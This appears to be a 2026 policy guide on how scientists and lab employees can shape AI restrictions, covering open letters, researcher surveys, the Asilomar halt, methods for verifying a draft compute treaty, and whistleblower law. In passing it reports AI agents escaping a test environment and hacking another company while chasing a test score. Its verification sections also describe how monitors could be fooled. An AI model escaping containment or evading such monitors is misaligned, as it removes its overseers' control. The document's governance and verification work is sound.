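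The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition, but it still drew a wide range of signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. None of the leading developers' chief executives signed. The condition for lifting the ban is vague, because "broad scientific consensus" could mean 60 per cent of AI researchers or 95 per cent.

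*The MisAnthropic Statement* targets Anthropic specifically and asks for no law. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic can reply that the legal speed limit Amodei wants would restrain every developer at once.

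The heads of ControlAI and PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They would have struggled to agree on a bill. The signatories also include a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and the Red Lines page lists Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to xAI. These ties don't make the charges false, but a journalist will ask about them. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, in an offering that raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

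Scientists who organise a statement can avoid part of this trade-off by publishing a general text with a list of specific measures underneath, and letting each person tick the ones they support. A legislator could then see how many signatories want a ban and how many want only testing. The organisers should also confirm every name by email, because the pause letter first appeared with false signatures, including one for Yann LeCun, who opposed it.

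### Surveys of AI researchers

A statement counts only the people who agree with it, so legislators need a survey to learn what the whole field thinks. The survey they hear about most is by AI Impacts, a research group that wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, 2,778 answered, or 15 per cent of those it reached. The invitation didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid participants.

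In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who got this version of the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

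Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts found that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, which is good evidence against the suspicion that worried people inflated the result. It doesn't answer Dietterich's objection to the framing, since someone who has never considered extinction may write 5 per cent just because the question presents it as a serious possibility.

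The same survey asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 38 per cent a faster one and 27 per cent the current one. Campaigners who quote the 5 per cent should expect the reply that researchers in 2023 were almost evenly split between slower and faster progress. The question didn't ask about laws, and researchers answered it long before AI agents hacked Hugging Face. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but was slow to publish the results.

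A larger survey by University College London asked "What worries you most about AI?" Of the 3,718 written answers, which were sorted by hand, only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, while 10.6 per cent named malicious use, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A further 4 per cent named the alignment or control of AI. These results may not contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud. The survey's response rate was only 4 per cent, according to AI Impacts.

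The most recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. A financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The panel was also chosen, so its views can't be assumed to represent the whole field.

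None of these surveys included a question about a ban. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a closer question, about when we should build AGI. The options were "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible" and as fast as possible. Putting that question to a large random sample of researchers now would give legislators more information than another open letter.

### Scientists who reject the case for restriction

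LeCun, who now runs an AI company, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and disagrees with both. He has compared regulating superhuman AI to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they existed. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that strict rules would leave a few large companies in control of the technology.

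His point about ability has held up worst. In July 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems in mathematics, all from an unreleased model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. His point about dominance may be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to do well on a test.

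Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who also invests in AI companies, said in 2023 that large firms were using the fear of extinction to obtain licensing rules that would crush their open-source rivals. His objection applies more to licensing than to a ban, and supporters of licensing could partly address it by exempting small models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against limiting who may build powerful models. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI changes society only as fast as people adopt it, which takes decades and leaves time to correct mistakes. They say limits would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope when something went wrong, and they would work on better defences instead, such as computer security. The main weakness of the argument about slow adoption is that a developer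 can use a model in-house the day it finishes training, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

Dietterich rejected the survey's framing and still signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Legislators shouldn't assume that a scientist who doubts extinction supports the companies.

### Advising and testifying

Scientists can offer evidence to lawmakers without being invited to a hearing. British select committees publish calls for written evidence that anyone may answer, and they usually choose witnesses from the people who write something useful. In Congress, committee staff choose witnesses, so a scientist should offer to brief the staff well before a hearing. University scientists in the United States should ask the committee for a written request for advice, because technical advice given in reply to one doesn't count towards a charity's lobbying limit.

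A good witness separates what is known from what is judgement, then says what would change that judgement. For example:

- Known: in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems.
- Judgement: within two years, developers may be unable to contain their best models.
- What would change it: outside specialists spend six months trying to get a leading model to escape, and fail.

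Most committee members will remember one number, so the witness should say which event it refers to, by when and under what conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three estimates in its notes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Without the same details for each estimate, a legislator can't tell how far the three men disagree.

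If a witness's forecast includes a date, people can also check it later. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to make biological weapons within two to three years. In July 2026, the research group SecureBio judged the risk of catastrophe from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons made with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, to be "very low but not negligible". The two aren't quite comparable, because Amodei was forecasting an ability, while the risk SecureBio judged also depends on safeguards and on whether anybody tries. A legislator could still fairly ask Amodei about his forecast.

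The House of Representatives makes outside witnesses disclose federal grants and foreign government money related to the hearing. Its form doesn't cover shares in AI companies, consulting fees or research grants from campaign donors. A witness should volunteer these at the start, because an opponent who finds them afterwards can use them to discredit the whole testimony.

### Whether expert agreement changes minds

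Campaigners hope that people who learn what scientists think will come to agree with them. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this worked. Czechs believed that only about half of doctors trusted the vaccines, when 90 per cent did. The researchers told a random part of their sample of about 2,100 people the real figure, and vaccination in that group rose by four to five percentage points and stayed higher for nine months.

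The results for political questions are weaker. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Večkalov and colleagues, covered more than 10,000 people. Those who read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming became slightly more convinced and worried, but no more willing to support public action. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014) that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for a policy.

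The most accurate message for supporters of AI restrictions would be that half of the researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent or more. They have no equivalent of the 97 per cent consensus among climate scientists. The survey figure might correct the belief that nobody in the field is worried, but if Večkalov's result also applies to AI, it will win few supporters for a law.

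### The recombinant DNA halt of 1974–75

Biologists have stopped a line of research by agreement. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so some feared that a modified strain could escape and spread a cancer gene or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. They advised only caution with other animal DNA. Berg had already shelved one of his own experiments with a monkey virus.

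The halt lasted about seven months, and Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and host bacteria less able to survive outside them. The group kept a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American work, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 as the feared accidents failed to happen.

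Scientists found it harder to hold back once they had more to gain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the clones and started again with an approved carrier. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the halt a mistake because the danger proved imaginary, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

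### What is different about AI

Berg's colleagues mostly worked at universities, so a few dozen people could stop the research by agreeing among themselves. Companies do most frontier AI work, so a professor who gives up AI research doesn't delay a training run. Berg said in 2008 that Asilomar had become harder to repeat even in biology, because so many biologists by then worked for companies and couldn't speak as freely.

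A refusal by outsiders also fails when the sponsor can hire someone else. In the mid-1980s thousands of American academics, including more than half the professors in the leading physics departments, pledged not to take money from Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. The Pentagon found other contractors, and the programme continued until the Cold War ended.

The biologists gave up a few narrow experiments for a few months and could do other work in the meantime. They also knew roughly how the halt would end, because they already had sealed laboratories and could breed weaker bacteria. AI developers have no equivalent containment they can trust, as the July escape showed, so a halt that waited for one would have no obvious end. The developers would also lose billions of dollars, while the biologists risked a few months' lead on a publication. More than a thousand employees of frontier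 companies wrote in July 2026 that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

Outside scientists have more influence over research that companies haven't started yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. These organisms would be built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. No company was selling mirror cells and nobody was close to making one, so stopping meant giving up very little. An AI scientist who sees a way to make training much more efficient could likewise withhold it, as PauseAI asks, though a company may find the same method a few months later.

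The NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules because biologists needed its grants. Frontier developers don't need public research money, but they do need advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

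## Scientists and engineers: designing and endorsing verification

Neither the United States nor China is likely to limit its AI development based only on the other's promise to do the same. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about a pause, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes his answer and describes equipment that might one day address part of his concern.

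Inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone is continuing banned research. A country can cheat by lying about a known data centre or by building a secret one, and a method that catches one may be useless against the other.

### The agreement to be checked

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the agreement. The draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

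| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Training above 10²² operations but within those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

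The ban on new models starts at a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would have stopped DeepSeek from training its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running their existing models.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

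The proposal outlines six stages. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration, limited data sharing, and research on verification. They then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate the limits and test the checks on chip use, and in the fourth the agreement takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely. Most of the engineering therefore has to happen before any government accepts a ban.

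### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Very few companies can make the chips. According to the draft, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector at the factory could record each chip's serial number, and others would check it when a company assembles the chip into a server, sells it and installs it. Under the draft, an owner must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

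A register like this catches new chips that go missing, but it does much less about chips that companies have already sold. For those, governments would need old sales records, a legal duty to report, and perhaps payments to owners who hand chips in. The draft estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China also makes some AI chips.

Governments could start a register with today's technology, but they would need cooperation from TSMC, and therefore from Taiwan. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

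*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over many sites.

### How large a hidden site would have to be

Suppose a country wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in secret, in 30 days. An H100 can do 989 × 10¹² operations a second, but a real training run uses perhaps 40 per cent of that. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so each chip does

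989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.025 × 10²¹ operations

and the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (1.025 × 10²¹), or about 97,500 chips. At 700 watts each, they draw 68 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs its own substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could also visit factories with a similar demand for power, such as aluminium smelters, to make sure that nobody has converted them.

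A country could hide the run more easily by spreading it over a year, which would take only about 8,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer, faster chips. The draft's ban also starts a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size takes about 975 H100s for a month or 80 for a year.

The draft calculates how quickly sites of different sizes could reach the banned amount of computation and how soon governments could find them. It assumes less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips, which together make each chip 2.5 times as fast as in the example above.

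| Site, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When governments should have found it | Use of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

For the small sites, governments would depend on sales records, informers and visits. The deadlines are proposed targets, and nobody has tried to meet them.

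### What inspectors can see

Inspectors visiting a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits "currently deployable" but warns that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Video tours are cheaper, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study of ways to enforce American export controls, classes them as relatively established. It suggests that countries could later use the same tools for an AI treaty.

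An inspector can't tell by looking whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Even if they could, occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because a site with 100,000 chips could break the ban in a few hours. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at declared sites. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

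The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no country has ever requested such an inspection.

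### Checking what the chips are running

An AI chip draws electric current in different patterns when it trains a model than when it answers questions, and a sensor can detect the difference without reading any data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Detection software trained only on permitted work flagged anything else. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

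This is a real trial with a good result, but it involved one chip, a small model and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. In two earlier studies that Kimpson cites, software trained on examples of forbidden work did well overall, but detection fell below 50 per cent against some disguises it hadn't seen. Kimpson's approach avoids that problem but depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it is failing. Inspectors can test the alarm by running known training, though this doesn't expose every kind of tampering.

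False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If every chip in a site of 100,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 270,000 a day. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Still, inspectors would probably have to ignore lone alarms and respond only when many chips raised one together, as chips in a large training run would.

Inspectors can also monitor the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every external link to compute a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors can pick a hash and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility checks without showing it to them. A passive splitter in the fibre lets the operator see everything sent to the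 inspectors and confirm that it contains no secrets.

The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It doesn't detect the work, and it can't stop someone from carrying the results out of the building on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

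Another option is to limit how much data the cables between groups of chips can carry. With today's methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. This design probably needs only small changes to existing equipment, but it would fail if someone found a way to train with much less communication.

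### Re-running a sample of the records

Data centres can keep records that let inspectors repeat part of a training run. The operator saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model. An inspector picks two consecutive snapshots, starts from the earlier one, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result matches the later one.

Inspectors also compare the records with the total work the chips could have done, to detect work the operator never recorded. For example, 10,000 H100s have 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If honest records and proven idle time account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are enough for about 2.8 × 10²³ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. That is too few to train a banned new model but more than the draft allows for further training of an old one, so the inspectors couldn't clear the site.

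They don't have to re-run everything. If a share *p* of the records is false and they check *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 1 per cent are false, 300 checks give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or a 95 per cent chance. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand.

But a site with 100,000 H100s does about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and 1 per cent of that is twelve times the draft's limit for a new model. A single run at that limit, 10²⁴ operations, would take up only 0.08 per cent of the site's yearly work. If each record covers the same amount of computing, inspectors would need about 3,700 checks for the same 95 per cent chance of catching that run.

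The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which records the inspectors will choose, and that re-running a false record always exposes it. The second assumption is doubtful because AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a dishonest operator might hide something within them. The inspectors also need a computer that both countries trust not to leak the models it re-runs, and nobody has built one for this purpose.

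### Devices in the chips or attached to them

A chip could in principle keep its own secure log of what it has run. In the draft paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think such features could give inspectors the clearest view of all. But the chip's maker would have to be trustworthy, and China has little reason to believe a log from a chip designed in America. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand attack by a competent government.

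Engineers could instead attach a guard processor to existing chips, in a case that destroys the device if someone opens it. The guard processor could compare the contents of each chip's memory with what the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test.

Proving a chip's location is simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the network may just be busy. The method also fails if someone copies the secret key with which the chip signs its replies. A version of this technique already exists, although *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls it novel. Reuters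 reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate which country a chip is in.

### Finding banned research

Better training methods would make the draft's compute limits outdated, along with the thresholds in domestic bills. The draft cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would come within the draft's limit in a little over four years. This is the strongest technical objection to checking chips alone, and it is why the draft also restricts research. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but would need the council's approval to keep them lower for longer.

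Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing than eight H100s can provide. The draft leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find them all. However, new ideas often fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them.

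Scher lists 28 ways of enforcing research limits. At companies known to have the skills, software could read the code and flag new training methods while hiding trade secrets from the human inspectors. Resident auditors could work there full-time, as they have in every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also check each large training run on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret team might still invent such a method but couldn't use the big data centres to exploit it.

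Interviews and whistleblowers are most useful against secret projects because they need no new technology. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. An interview can reveal that a colleague is missing or that a story is inconsistent, but it fails against people who lie well, and lie detectors can't reliably identify them.

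Whistleblowers can report a project that satellites would miss, but only if someone inside objects to it and has a safe way to report it. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, though their legal protection today depends on where they live. Financial rewards may also help. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

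Verification gets harder as AI takes over the research. A secret project would need fewer people, so fewer could be interviewed or blow the whistle. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research unaided, because a country would then need only chips and a capable model.

### Six layers

Since every method misses something, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six:

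1. security features built into chips
2. devices that intercept data between chips
3. sensors for power and other physical signals
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

They think each of the six layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. If each layer independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance of escaping all six would be 0.5⁶, or under 2 per cent. Real layers aren't fully independent, because a government that can hide a data centre from satellites can probably also choose staff who won't talk.

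The last three are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say the first three can probably be circumvented until engineers solve a list of open problems, including how to make server cases tamper-proof and how to predict the power a declared task should use. Their report covers only rules for thousands of chips running for months, so it doesn't show that anyone could enforce the draft's 16-chip limit.

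### What an endorsement should say

Scientists who sign the Statement on Superintelligence or the Global Call for AI Red Lines tell governments that a limit is desirable. Negotiators also need to know whether anyone can verify compliance. An expert who endorses a verification method should state exactly which claim it can check, how much confidence the check provides, and what access inspectors must have. The expert should wait to endorse it until people outside the design team have seriously tried to defeat it.

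An endorsement of the current sensor might read: "With a probe on the power supply and a recording that the operator could not influence, this method detects training on one H200 when the operator does not adapt." This is less stirring than an appeal, but it lets a negotiator see what a treaty would still need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agreements using chips, also states its limits. It assesses only technical feasibility and does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, or consumer chips.

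Even if a method catches all of *n* independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. For Kimpson's 188 episodes, that is 1.6 per cent. This bound applies only to hidden training of the kind tested, so we can't use it to estimate how often the method would miss an opponent who studies the detector and tries something else.

The next test should therefore include such an opponent. A university with a few hundred chips could let one team run the cluster and try to hide a forbidden task while another team inspects it. Both teams should get the full design, a budget and a prize for winning. They could publish how often the inspectors lost but tell only the designers how the other team beat them, since a detailed public account would help real cheats.

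Scientists and engineers who design or endorse verification should disclose their interests. Scher helped write the draft treaty and now works at an institute that wants AI development to stop, studying whether research limits like the draft's can be verified. Chip companies have the opposite interest, because a register and inspections would cost them money. An endorsement of verification would be more credible from an engineer who has no stake in the treaty or who opposes it.

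### Leaking secrets and refusing access

Governments and companies will object that inspectors could steal secrets. The files that contain a frontier model are worth billions of dollars, and some data centres do military work. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data and allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. Hashes and trusted computers would reduce the risk further once they exist. But less intrusive checks make it easier to cheat at military sites, where a government would most like to cheat, and no design yet gives inspectors full confidence without revealing any secrets.

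A state may also refuse to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues reply that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation, so that other countries can respond without proving what is inside the site. Satellites and intelligence agencies can also gather evidence without the state's permission. These measures work against a small country that fears sanctions, but they are less convincing against the United States or China, because the system depends on their consent.

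The United States and China have said almost nothing publicly about inspections. Their AI talks earlier in 2026 ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September they set up what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but the quoted passages don't mention inspectors.

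Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). This commitment would be even harder to verify than a limit on training, because nobody outside a command centre can tell whether an officer considered a decision before approving it.

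The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, so China may suspect that the real purpose of a chip register is to enforce them.

### How scientists prepared the nuclear test ban

American and Soviet scientists worked for decades on a similar problem, how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on a network of about 170 ground stations that could detect most nuclear explosions above five kilotons. A few months later, new American data showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union saw the revised figures as an American excuse to back out. Scientists who endorse a method for verifying AI restrictions before anyone has tested it properly could cause a similar dispute.

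Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the dispute over a nuclear test ban had narrowed to the number of inspections allowed each year on Soviet soil. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, but that year they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal. AI negotiators could likewise start by restricting very large training runs and leave the small ones until verification methods improve.

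Scientists kept working on ways to detect underground tests. In 1986, while the American and Soviet governments were still arguing about access, a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. Two years later, each government measured an explosion at the other's site. By the time countries signed a complete test ban in 1996, experts from many of them had spent twenty years designing and rehearsing a worldwide monitoring network. The network has since detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

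AI specialists have begun to make contacts of this kind. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) urges them to prepare the technical work even while a deal looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Chinese and Western researchers co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws on past cooperation between the US and China.

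No foreign instrument can detect a few dozen chips in a basement, whereas seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Even good monitoring doesn't guarantee that a treaty will take effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it.

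## Lab employees: reporting danger through lawful channels

Inspectors and regulators depend on insiders who have a safe way to report what they know. Whistleblower laws protect employees of AI companies only if they report certain problems to certain people, and an employee who misjudges either can be fired and have no legal claim. This section is general information, not legal advice.

### Protected disclosure, breach of confidence and public comment

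A protected disclosure is a report of danger or wrongdoing for which an employer cannot legally retaliate. Suppose an engineer knows that, during a test, a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, and that the company left the result out of a legally required report. Telling the California attorney general would normally be a protected disclosure.

Sending the test logs to a journalist would probably be a breach of confidence, a breach of the duty to keep the employer's information secret. The company could dismiss the engineer and sue, even if everything in the logs was true. Saying on a podcast that AI companies are moving too fast is public comment. It isn't a breach of confidence if the engineer reveals nothing secret, but whistleblower laws mostly don't protect it.

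Most of these laws protect employees who turn out to be mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds for their belief.

### From the first note to the report

Employees should start by writing down what they saw, on their own paper or device, without taking anything from the company. A useful note gives the date, the people present, what they said, and the name and location of each relevant document, so that an investigator can demand the documents later. Employees who forward a file to a personal account or photograph a screen give the employer a reason to fire them that is unrelated to the danger. American courts have sometimes excused people who copied documents they needed for a report, but employees should consult a lawyer before deciding to copy anything. The note may contain secrets, so only the lawyer should see it.

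The next step is to find a lawyer with no ties to the company, since the company's lawyers represent the company. In Britain the charity Protect runs a free advice line. In the United States, Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project represent some whistleblowers without charge, and the National Whistleblower Center helps people find a lawyer. The Signals Network offers legal and psychological support in the United States and Europe.

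Two other groups focus on technology. The AI Whistleblower Initiative passes anonymised questions from lab employees to outside experts, so employees can check whether a concern is well founded without revealing secrets. Psst.org stores insiders' accounts and looks for others who have seen the same thing. Employees on work visas also need immigration advice, because H-1B holders in the US normally have only 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.

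The lawyer can then identify which law applies, which depends mostly on where the employee works and whether the conduct is illegal or only dangerous. That law determines who may receive the report. Reporting inside the company is often the quickest way to get a problem fixed, but it warns the people responsible, and in a team of five they may easily guess who complained.

The employee should keep the report short, name the rule the company may have broken or the harm that may follow, separate what they saw from what they infer, and tell the recipient where the evidence is. They should also ask for a written acknowledgement.

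After that, the employee keeps a dated record of how managers treat them. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) counts firing, demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable work as retaliation under California law. Some deadlines for challenging retaliation are short. A British employee has seven days after a dismissal to ask a tribunal for interim relief, an order that can continue their salary until the full hearing. An American who relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

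### The law in December 2026

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's frontier AI act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
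| California, general law | All employees | Any breach of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, general law | Current and former employees, some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
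| US, Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in writing | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| US, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders and certain other frauds | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay |
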